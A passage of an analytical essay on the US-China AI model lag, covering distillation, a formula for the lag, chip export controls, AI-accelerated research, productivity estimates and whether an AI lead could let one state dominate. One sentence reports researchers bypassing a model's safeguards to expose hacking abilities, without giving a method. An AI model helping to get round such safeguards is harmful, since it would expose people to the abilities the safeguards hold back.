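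Unlike the sceptics, Thezvi thinks Fable was probably the main source of the distilled data, but he also thinks distillation is "nothing close to the whole story". He points to the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is the largest open-weight model yet. He also says its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the Chinese trend line. If a sudden gain from Fable had produced Kimi K3, we would expect it to be above that line. But this doesn't rule out distillation in general, because Chinese companies may have been distilling American models for as long as the trend has lasted.

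Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag, but the evidence that it is the core of Chinese AI development is weak. Unlike the other routes, distillation alone cannot put a company in the lead, because a company can distil only what a stronger model already does.

### A simple model of the lag

The compute needed for a fixed capability also falls as developers find better training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, when GPT-2 was released. One estimate is that the compute needed for the early, most expensive stage of training falls by a factor of 3 each year. For all stages together, estimates range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 10 each year.

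An illustration shows what this does to a lag. Suppose the leader has *k* times the follower's compute, both countries' compute grows *g*-fold a year, and better methods make each unit of compute go *c* times as far each year for both. Capability depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency. If the follower starts with one unit, then after *t* years

follower's effective compute = (*g* × *c*)^*t*

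leader's effective compute = *k* × (*g* × *c*)^*t*.

The follower reaches the leader's present level after a lag *L*, when its own growth has made up the factor *k*:

(*g* × *c*)^*L* = *k*, so *L* = ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *c*) years.

The shares of world compute give *k* = 7. Compute for training grew four- to fivefold a year for a long time, so take *g* = 5, and take *c* = 3. The lag is then ln 7 / ln 15 = 0.72 years, or about 8.6 months. Other estimates of the two growth rates change the answer by a few months:

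| Growth in compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Lag when *k* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 8.6 months |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 6.0 months |
| 3.3-fold (all AI chips) | 3-fold | 10.2 months |
| 3.3-fold (all AI chips) | 10-fold | 6.7 months |

The measured lag of around seven months is within this range.

The formula for the lag does not include the date *t*, so the lag stays the same for as long as *k*, *g* and *c* do. A large advantage in compute therefore need not produce a growing lag. To increase the lag, the leader must keep increasing its advantage, and each increase adds little. Doubling *k* from 7 to 14 adds only about three months. This explains why American companies haven't pulled away despite having so much more compute, and why a steady lag is not evidence that compute is unimportant.

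### Where the model goes wrong

Only part of a country's compute goes into any one training run. The total is divided among several companies, which also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's compute for research and development went into the final training of its models, and they report similar proportions for Chinese companies. A Chinese company's disadvantage could therefore be much smaller than sevenfold if it put most of its chips into one model, or larger if it had to use many of them to serve millions of users.

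Epoch AI's estimates for individual models suggest that *c* isn't the same for both countries either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0 on Epoch AI's index after training on about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 with about 4.0 × 10^24, an eighth as much. If better methods reduced the compute needed threefold a year for everyone, matching Claude in May should still have taken about three quarters of its compute. DeepSeek used roughly a sixth of that. Each score could be about three points too high or six points too low, so errors in opposite directions could add up to about nine points. A sixfold difference in compute corresponds to about 12 points on this index.

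DeepSeek may have had better methods, or it may have saved compute by distilling. The agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek distilled, and in this case the dates make that possible. The estimates may also be incomplete, since they wouldn't include any compute that an American company used to produce answers DeepSeek trained on.

Efficiency also differs between companies in the same country. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, but GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher.

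Model scores also suggest that followers do better than their share of compute would predict. On Epoch AI's index, a model gains about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A follower with a sevenfold disadvantage in compute should therefore score about 13 points lower. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones in early 2026. That gap corresponds to 3.4 times less effective compute, about half the sevenfold disadvantage. Copying or good engineering could explain this, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

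There is also evidence against equal efficiency that favours the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but 1.5-fold at small scale. A follower without enough compute for the largest runs would then gain less from the same published ideas. Chinese companies train on a fairly large scale, so they would face only part of this disadvantage, but it would grow if they fell further behind in compute.

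### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to try to increase *k*. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. The lag is now months, but without the controls *k* would probably be lower and the lag shorter still. Compute constrains Chinese laboratories, which "talk about it all the time", according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot had to stop registering new users within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it ran short of compute.

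The restrictions have been leaky. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips in other countries, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University describes a black market. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls restrict, and used others in Thailand. If that is true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what a company can do with the chips it may legally buy. The week before its release, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". How surprising the release was, and how embarrassing for SemiAnalysis, depends partly on how much compute Moonshot had.

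American policy has also moved both ways. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The GB300 was still restricted in July 2026. According to *The Myth of the AI Race*, the reasoning behind the H200 decision was that sales earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers on American technology without endangering the American lead. In the illustration above, if H200 sales raised the Chinese share of world compute from 10 to 15 percent with the American share unchanged, the lag would shrink by about 1.8 months. Tighter controls would have effects of a similar size. For the lag to grow from six and a half months to nine, as Tom's Hardware has suggested it may, *k* would have to rise by about three quarters.

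By these numbers, the controls will not produce a lead of several years. The numbers matter more for how much AI each country can run at once, which is directly proportional to its compute.

### Running many agents

With enough chips, a trained model can run as thousands of AI agents at once. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very unequal amounts of AI labour. Kimi K3's weights are public, but the model is too large for one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers. Anika Somaia, a DeepMind employee quoted in The Decoder, said that a small laboratory may be able to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one". Kimi K3 also costs nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.94 against $1.04. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, but these give no sign that China can make up for scarce chips by running much cheaper models at the frontier.

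A better model and more chips reinforce each other. Cunningham and colleagues express effective AI labour as the compute for running models multiplied by a quality factor, and older estimates imply that each point on Epoch AI's index raises that factor by 16 to 35 percent. With an eight-point lead, each unit of the leader's compute would be worth 3 to 11 times as much as the follower's. If the leader also had seven times the compute, it would have roughly 20 to 80 times the follower's AI labour. These numbers are very rough because the underlying study dates from 2023. Still, a gap that seems small on an ordinary test could be large for a company that wants AI to do its research.

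### Keeping the best models secret

A follower can't distil a model without querying it. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that the options include shortening the reasoning or switching the user to a weaker model without notice. An honest customer suspected by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing why.

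Washington might also restrict access to models. Fortune (2026) reported that it briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and exposed its hacking abilities. The controls were meant to protect security rather than extend the US lead, but they set a precedent for treating access to a model as an export. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, thinks the United States is discovering that it may have to treat what its models produce "as a form of technology transfer", as it already treats chips.

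The most effective protection would be for a company to keep its best models internal and say nothing about how they work. This would limit both distillation and the spread of published methods. It would also be expensive, because companies sell access to their models, and the prospect of revenue helps them raise money for more compute. A company might accept that cost if using the model for its own research was worth more than selling access to it.

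### AI that speeds up its owner's research

If AI helps its owner find better methods, the leader's *c* may rise above the follower's, and the lag will no longer be constant. In the same illustration, if the leader's efficiency starts to grow sixfold a year while the follower's still grows threefold, the ratio of their effective compute doubles every year.

| Years after the leader speeds up | Leader's effective compute compared with the follower's | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
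|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 times | 8.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 1 | 14 times | 9.3 months | 11.7 months |
| 2 | 28 times | 11.8 months | 14.8 months |
| 3 | 56 times | 14.2 months | 17.8 months |

This assumes that the follower never speeds up. If good enough AI is all it takes to speed up research, the follower will get the same boost when it reaches the same capability, 8.6 months later. The lag will then stay at 8.6 months, although the ratio of effective compute will have risen from 7 to about 11.5. For the lag to keep growing, the leader must have a boost that the follower can't reproduce, for example because the follower lacks the chips to run enough agents or the leader keeps the resulting methods secret.

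There is good evidence that AI already does a large part of the work at American AI companies. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. In September 2026 it also reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate this, and people still supervise the work. In an internal comparison of research decisions in April 2026, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

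None of these numbers measures *c*. Producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because other steps become the limit. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code is now the constraint at Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the company still thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because it sees no flattening in the trends so far.

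Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the process can keep itself going. They ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Better AI has to produce more research, which has to produce better methods, which have to produce AI that is better still. Progress accelerates if a gain comes back larger than it started, which in their model means

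*R* × *E* × *S* > 1.

*R* is the return to research, or growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *R* is about 1. *S* is the 6.5 index points that come with each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. *E* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and it has to exceed a threshold of 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

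Nobody has measured *E* directly. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The gain was not clearly above zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because the engineers were judging their own productivity. The true value of *E* may therefore be well below 9 percent. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

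The conclusion depends on how fast efficiency has been growing, which researchers disagree about. If it has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, while research effort has only tripled, then *R* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. An average over 16 points could also hide a much larger gain from the latest models. But research may run short of compute for experiments, and AI may improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, while the most important discoveries still depend on people. I.J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines, did not account for such limits.

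However, the gap can widen without self-sustaining acceleration. In the table above, the leader speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate, and the gap grows as long as the follower can't do the same. So the finding that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself is less reassuring about divergence than about an explosion.

Published lags would be slow to reveal such a change, because for the first 8.6 months after a speed-up the follower would still be matching models that the leader built before it. If American research sped up in the spring of 2026, the Chinese lag measured that autumn could still have been about seven months. The scores of the best American models would show the speed-up sooner. Doubling *c* from 3 to 6 would make those scores rise about 4.5 points a year faster on Epoch AI's index.

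## Whether countries' productivity gains will be similar

A country whose AI models are seven months behind won't necessarily be poorer for it. Its income depends on productivity, the amount it produces with its workers and equipment, and a firm can raise its productivity with AI that somebody else built. The case for expecting similar gains in the United States and China consists of four claims:

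- Most of the economic gain comes from using AI throughout the economy, and little of it from owning the best model.
- A model that is a few months old is good enough for most work.
- Cheap models and open-weight models give a rival's firms access to AI of that quality.
- The gains therefore depend on how widely and how well firms adopt AI, and having the best model gives a country no automatic advantage in adoption.

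If all four are true, a lead in models won't by itself make the gains unequal. But two countries with the same AI will still gain different amounts if one is better at using it.

### Why use may matter more than invention

Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Many industries use them, they keep improving for decades, and people invent other things that depend on them. The productivity gains tend to come late. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor, but much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

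In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this idea to explain how countries become great powers. He argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by dominating a new industry early. An older theory attributes a country's rise to early dominance, which lets it collect the profits while its lead lasts. In Ding's account, spreading the technology takes decades and depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each industry than on having the best inventors.

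One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States replaced Britain as the most productive large economy. The older theory would have predicted Germany, which dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding argues that the United States took the lead because its firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, helped by common standards and by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers.

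The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources, so this case alone can't prove the theory. The political scientist Daniel Drezner titled his review of Ding's book "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" (in Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). Politics does affect the spread of AI, since Washington restricts the chips that Chinese firms need to run it.

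Ding's theory predicts that countries with access to the same technology will gain unequally from it, depending on their skills and institutions. People often cite him against the idea of a race to the best model, and his theory does support the claim that inventing a technology gives a country no automatic advantage in using it.

### Whether slightly older models are good enough

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* that the best American and Chinese models already differ only slightly in many practical uses, such as drafting text, summarising and translating documents, writing routine code and answering customers. He gives no measurements, but his claim fits the benchmark results, in which the two countries' models score about the same on easier tasks.

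Surveys of firms suggest that something other than model quality is holding back productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no impact over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Most American firms saw no effect even though they could buy the best models available, so a Chinese competitor using a model from eight months earlier would have missed very little.

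Alternatively, the surveyed firms may have seen no impact because the models were not yet good enough, and a better one might suddenly make a difference. If a company wants AI to complete a 12-hour engineering job without help, a model that can manage only four hours may be useless, however cheap it is, while one that can manage 12 replaces a day and a half of work. A follower would then gain nothing from using AI for that kind of work until its own models reached the same level. But this would only delay its gains, unless the leader used the time to get further ahead.

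Chinese firms have access to good models because Chinese companies make them. According to The Wire China (2026), by mid-2025 developers were downloading more models from China than from any other country on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Chinese models had recently passed American ones in their weekly share of tokens processed. Token counts don't measure the value of that use, since a million tokens of idle chat count the same as a million tokens of engineering.

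This supply of open models may not last. JPMorganChase's report *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says the cost of keeping up has led some Chinese developers to move away from open models. Losing these models would hurt foreign users more than Chinese ones, who could still pay for access. Price is also less of an advantage near the frontier, where Kimi K3 costs nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol.

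### Which country uses AI more

Having the best AI models doesn't automatically make a country the biggest user of AI. American and Chinese companies make the leading models, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States 21st in use, with 31.3 percent of working-age people using AI, and the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1 percent. However, the countries at the top are mostly small and rich, and the measure counts anyone who uses AI, whether once or all day.

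Comparing the United States with China is much harder. An earlier edition of Microsoft's estimate puts the share of working-age adults who use generative AI at 26.3 percent in the United States and 15.4 percent in China, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft infers these numbers from activity on Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China.

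China's official internet statistics office counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, as Cao (2026) reported in the state newspaper *China Daily*. That is more than 42 percent of the population. Microsoft's figure of 15.4 percent would mean only about 150 million working-age users. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) gives the highest figure, 89 percent, but its survey covered only adults who are online.

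American figures for AI adoption vary just as widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census Bureau's data with two other surveys. In one, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work. In the other, firms that had adopted AI employed 78 percent of the labour force, as TechInformed reports.

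| What the source counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, earlier edition) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Whole population, December 2025 (official Chinese count) | no figure | over 42% |
| Online adults who used AI in the past year (S&P Global) | no figure | 89% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work, November 2025 (Allen) | 41% | no figure |
| Firms that use AI, December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau) | 17–20% | no figure |
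| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI (TechInformed) | 78% | no figure |

The American figures of about 18 and 78 percent can both be right. The Census Bureau counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 200,000 as one firm each, while the bank counts for far more in the 78 percent figure, and large firms use AI more. The questions also differed. It would therefore be a mistake to compare China's 89 percent with America's 18 percent, or America's 78 percent with China's 15 percent.

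Only Microsoft's estimate covers both countries, and it is least reliable for China. The Wire China accepts that use is lower there than in the United States. It attributes the gap to weak demand, since good Chinese models are easy to get, and notes that Alibaba and Tencent were offering people cash to try theirs. It adds that Chinese companies build AI into apps people already use, which can inflate the number of users. The official count may therefore be too high, but Microsoft's estimate is probably too low, and it isn't clear which country has the larger share of users.

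No good comparison exists for firms, which matter more for productivity. Yotzov and colleagues describe their data as the first representative international data on firms' use of AI, but it leaves out China. According to Caixin Global (2026), McKinsey's head in China thinks Chinese companies are the most active adopters but have trouble turning use into business value. This is a consultant's impression, but if it is right, Chinese firms are in much the same position as the Western executives who use AI and see no impact.

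Politics could slow adoption in either country. A JPMorganChase report cites two Chinese rulings that employers cannot dismiss workers because of AI. A firm that can't dismiss people may save little by automating their jobs, unless it finds them other useful work. The report also finds opposition in the United States from both parties over lost jobs and data centres' effect on electricity bills.

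### Money, computing power and robots

JPMorganChase puts American companies' spending on AI in 2025 at $490 billion and Chinese companies' at $98 billion. It also cites an OECD estimate that the United States received 75 percent of the world's venture capital for AI and China 5 percent. These figures leave out much of the Chinese government's support, and they measure spending rather than productivity gains. If good models spread quickly, Chinese firms will also use the advances that American investors paid for. JPMorganChase finds no economy-wide productivity gain yet.

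Part of that money goes to data centres, though, and their capacity is much harder to share than a model. The United States has about seven times China's AI compute and a quarter of its population, so it has nearly 30 times as much compute per person. The comparison is crude, because American companies also serve foreign customers and use many chips for training. But even if only half of American compute were available for domestic use, the United States would have more than ten times as much per person as China.

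How much a shortage of compute matters depends on how people use AI. An office worker who asks a chatbot a few questions a day needs little compute, so China can probably supply hundreds of millions of such users. A firm that keeps a hundred AI agents working all day needs far more. The claim that the leading country has no automatic advantage in adoption is therefore much stronger if AI is used as an office tool than if it replaces workers.

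China's advantage is in factories, where it accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, by Graylin's count. JPMorganChase thinks this puts China in a good position to gain from AI in manufacturing. However, most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so their number mainly measures older automation. China's lead in installations would become a bigger advantage if AI allowed robots to handle varied work, because Chinese firms already know how to build, install and maintain them.

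### An estimate for each country

The most detailed comparison of future gains comes from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They start with an estimated productivity gain for a reference country and adjust it for each other country or region *i*:

gain*ᵢ* = reference gain × (*Pᵢ* × *Eᵢ*) / (*P*ref × *E*ref) × *Aᵢ*.

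*P* is preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *E* is exposure, the share of jobs in occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. *A* is access to chips, data and other AI technology, where 1 means full access. The economists then put these gains into a model of the world economy. In the model, firms respond by investing more, so output rises more than productivity.

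| Extra output after ten years | If AI's effect is small | If AI's effect is large |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

China gains about two thirds as much as the United States. In the case with the larger effect, this would raise American output relative to China's by 1.8 percent. In most recent years, China's official annual growth rate has exceeded America's by more than that.

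This gap does not depend on who owns the best model, because Cerutti and colleagues give China full access to AI in every scenario. They assume, without testing, that Chinese firms can get good enough AI. If export controls reduced China's access by a fifth, its productivity gain would be a fifth smaller.

China gains less mainly because a smaller share of its workers do jobs that AI affects. The paper points to China's specialisation in manufacturing and to the smaller share of highly exposed jobs in its other sectors. The mix of sectors seems to matter less than the jobs within them. Weighting the paper's three broad sectors by their share of the economy gives an exposure of about 0.41 for China and 0.66 for the United States. With the American mix of sectors but its own jobs within each, China would reach only 0.43.

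The method may underestimate China's gain, because it measures exposure through people's jobs. The economists acknowledge in a footnote that robots and machines in Chinese factories may benefit more than this measure implies. A newer IMF paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimates savings in labour costs from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. These records are of little use for studying China, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

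The size of the effect is even less certain than its distribution. Cerutti and colleagues cite two estimates that use the same method and differ tenfold. Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is 6.8 percent. The estimates differ mainly because Acemoglu expects firms to find AI profitable for 4.6 percent of tasks, while Aghion and Bunel expect 30 percent. Both estimates date from before firms had agents that could work alone for many hours.

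### What an eight-month lag costs

Suppose AI adds a fraction *g* to the leader's growth each year, and the follower gets the same boost *L* months later. Leaving aside all other differences between them,

leader's output / follower's output = (1 + *g*)^(*L*/12).

If AI adds 1.5 percent a year to output, an eight-month lag leaves the leader's output about 1 percent higher than the follower's. If it adds 30 percent a year, the same lag leaves the leader's output about 19 percent higher. The last column of the table uses a three-year lag, which could easily arise if one country's firms were slower to adopt AI.

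| Extra growth from AI per year | Leader's advantage, 8-month lag | Leader's advantage, 3-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 16% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 33% |
| 30% | 19% | 120% |

At 1.5 percent, the lag in models hardly matters, and a country that adopts AI three years sooner will be ahead even if its models are eight months behind. The IMF's larger estimate for the United States is only about 0.5 percent a year. At that rate, an eight-month delay reduces output by about 0.35 percent, a fifth of the difference due to the two countries' jobs and preparedness.

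Countries' productivity gains will therefore be similar only if growth stays moderate. No large economy has grown by 30 percent a year for long, and the surveys of firms contain no sign that one is about to. But the people who most want to win the race to AGI often expect such growth, so evidence from office chatbots won't change their minds. If they are right, the lag probably wouldn't stay at eight months either, because a leader growing that fast could pay for much more compute.

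### Asymmetric bipolarity

Kahl forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States and China are the two AI powers but lead in different domains. American companies would stay ahead in the most advanced models and the services that use them. Chinese companies would gain ground by selling slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and by putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks American sales of H200 chips to China make this outcome more likely, because China could do both with "good enough" computing power.

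In JPMorganChase's view, the US government is betting on the most capable models and the Chinese government on using AI as widely as possible. It judges that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but that China is gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse. The report's scorecard reflects its authors' judgement, so it is better evidence of how informed observers see the competition than of how it will end.

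Kahl's forecast fits the situation in 2026 well, but it holds for the future only if a lead in one domain doesn't spill over into the others. In the letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, Dan Wang recalls someone at a San Francisco party telling him he no longer needed to worry about the future of manufacturing, "because AI will solve it for us". Wang was unconvinced, and advises the United States to revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI. But if advanced AI could design factories and train robots, America's lead in models would eventually erode China's lead in manufacturing. The spillover could also go the other way, if robots in Chinese factories produced data that American companies couldn't get.

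Countries that lead in different domains may also gain different amounts. JPMorganChase considers it an open question whether AI will do more for services or for manufacturing. Services are a larger part of both the US and Chinese economies than manufacturing, which favours the United States if AI remains mostly software. If capable robots become cheap, China could gain more than the IMF estimates.

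### The gap to other countries

The United States and China could end up with similar gains while most other countries fall further behind. The IMF estimates that low-income countries would gain half as much as the United States in percentage terms, and much less in money. A 5.4 percent gain on an income of $80,000 is $4,320, while a 2.7 percent gain on $1,000 is $27.

Use of AI is already unequal. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South, and that use grew nearly twice as fast in the North. Open-weight models help, but a firm still needs electricity, computers and people who know how to use AI.

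Export restrictions could widen the gap. In one scenario from Cerutti and colleagues, low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have half the access to AI technology that rich countries have. Their gain falls by about one percentage point on average, while the American and Chinese gains hardly change. In another scenario, these countries are as prepared as the best performers among their peers. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, partly because fewer of their workers do jobs that AI can help with.

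## Whether a lead in AI could let one state dominate

An eight-month lead in AI is worth about 1 percent of a country's output if AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Few people would risk a disaster for that. Those who want the United States to race usually have a much larger prize in mind, the power to decide the world's future.

A lead that let one state dominate would be a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as enough technological and other advantages for "complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out.

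Leopold Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". According to a reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, and thinks superintelligence would speed up every field of science and so produce new weapons.

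Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, proposes that a coalition of democracies gain "robust military superiority," partly by denying its rivals chips. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred a deal to a fight. Mateusz treats all three phrases as names for the same thing. But Amodei's version is weaker than Bostrom's, because a state that can still choose whether to take a deal is not completely dominated.

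*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a strategic monopoly would not. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition when the rival is China or the United States.

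The argument that a lead in AI would bring domination needs five premises:

1. AI could give a state the means to dominate even a nuclear-armed rival.
2. One state gets AI of that kind before any other.
3. Its lead lasts long enough to turn the AI into usable power.
4. Its rivals cannot stop it.
5. It would use its power to dominate.

### Whether AI could provide the means

Aschenbrenner's most concrete suggestion is that superintelligent AI could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. According to an article by the legal research institute LawAI, also published in Lawfare, the state with this AI would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. The article expresses doubt that nuclear arsenals would be so vulnerable.

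Hendrycks and his co-authors make an argument that relies less on any single weapon. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military invention, so its sole owner might overwhelm other states as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also accepts that a "wonder weapon" of this sort is possible.

The political scientist James Fearon objects to this kind of reasoning in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with RAND. He argues that if we can assume AI has any power that physics allows, we can imagine unlimited threats and have no way to prepare for them. He adds that racing wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

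Fearon therefore looks for things that superintelligence could not do. It couldn't predict which way an army will attack if a general decides in private by tossing a coin. It couldn't forecast events that depend on vast numbers of interactions nobody can observe. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, trained people and thousands of small decisions that those people disagree about.

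Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a fair reason not to rule out the possibility, but it gives little support for spending heavily on a race, because a government can't estimate how long it would need to build a weapon that nobody can describe.

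The size of the advantage matters as well. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These wars suggest that beating an army is easier than ruling a country. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have met most attempts at contact with violence, but this is weaker evidence because outsiders have little to gain there and have not seriously tried to conquer it. A state that could remove its rival's nuclear weapons, however, might not need to occupy the country, because it could dictate terms by threatening the rival's cities.

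### Whether one state would get there first

Some state will always have the most capable AI, so whether it could dominate depends on how far ahead it is. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney points out that there is no threshold at which arriving a week early brings supremacy. He writes that China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

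Suppose the leader goes from AGI to superintelligence in 12 months, as in Aschenbrenner's timetable, and a rival takes the same steps eight months later. The leader will be alone with superintelligence for eight months, but the rival will already have had AGI for four months when that period begins, and can use it to work on defences.

The lag might not stay at eight months. If AI speeds up the leader's research and the follower can't do the same, the gap will grow. The leader's government also has to obtain the AI, which private companies own in both countries. China might also become the leader, a possibility that American advocates of racing mention mainly as a reason to hurry.

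### Whether the lead would last long enough

It is tempting to say that a lead is useless if building a weapon takes longer than the lag, but the follower has to build its weapon too. Let *L* be the lag in AI, and suppose each state needs some time *T* to turn the AI into a weapon in service. The leader's head start in weapons is then

head start = *L* + *T*follower − *T*leader.

If both states need two years to build the weapon, the leader will still have it eight months before its rival. But a long building time gives the rival more time to notice and prepare a defence, and for most of that time the rival will have equally good AI to help it. The rival also doesn't have to match the weapon if it can find a cheaper way to survive it.

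A state that is slow to approve new models for military use can lose its whole lead. According to Graylin, approving a model for secret American military work can take more than 12 months, while Chinese agencies face far shorter delays. If American approval took 12 months and Chinese approval took four, an eight-month American lead would disappear. Graylin mentions reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old, because newer models were still awaiting approval. A government that expected its lead to let it dominate the world would presumably skip the approval process, but it would then be trusting its survival to a system that nobody had properly tested.

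Some precedents give a rough idea of *T* for different kinds of power:

| Kind of power | What takes the time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
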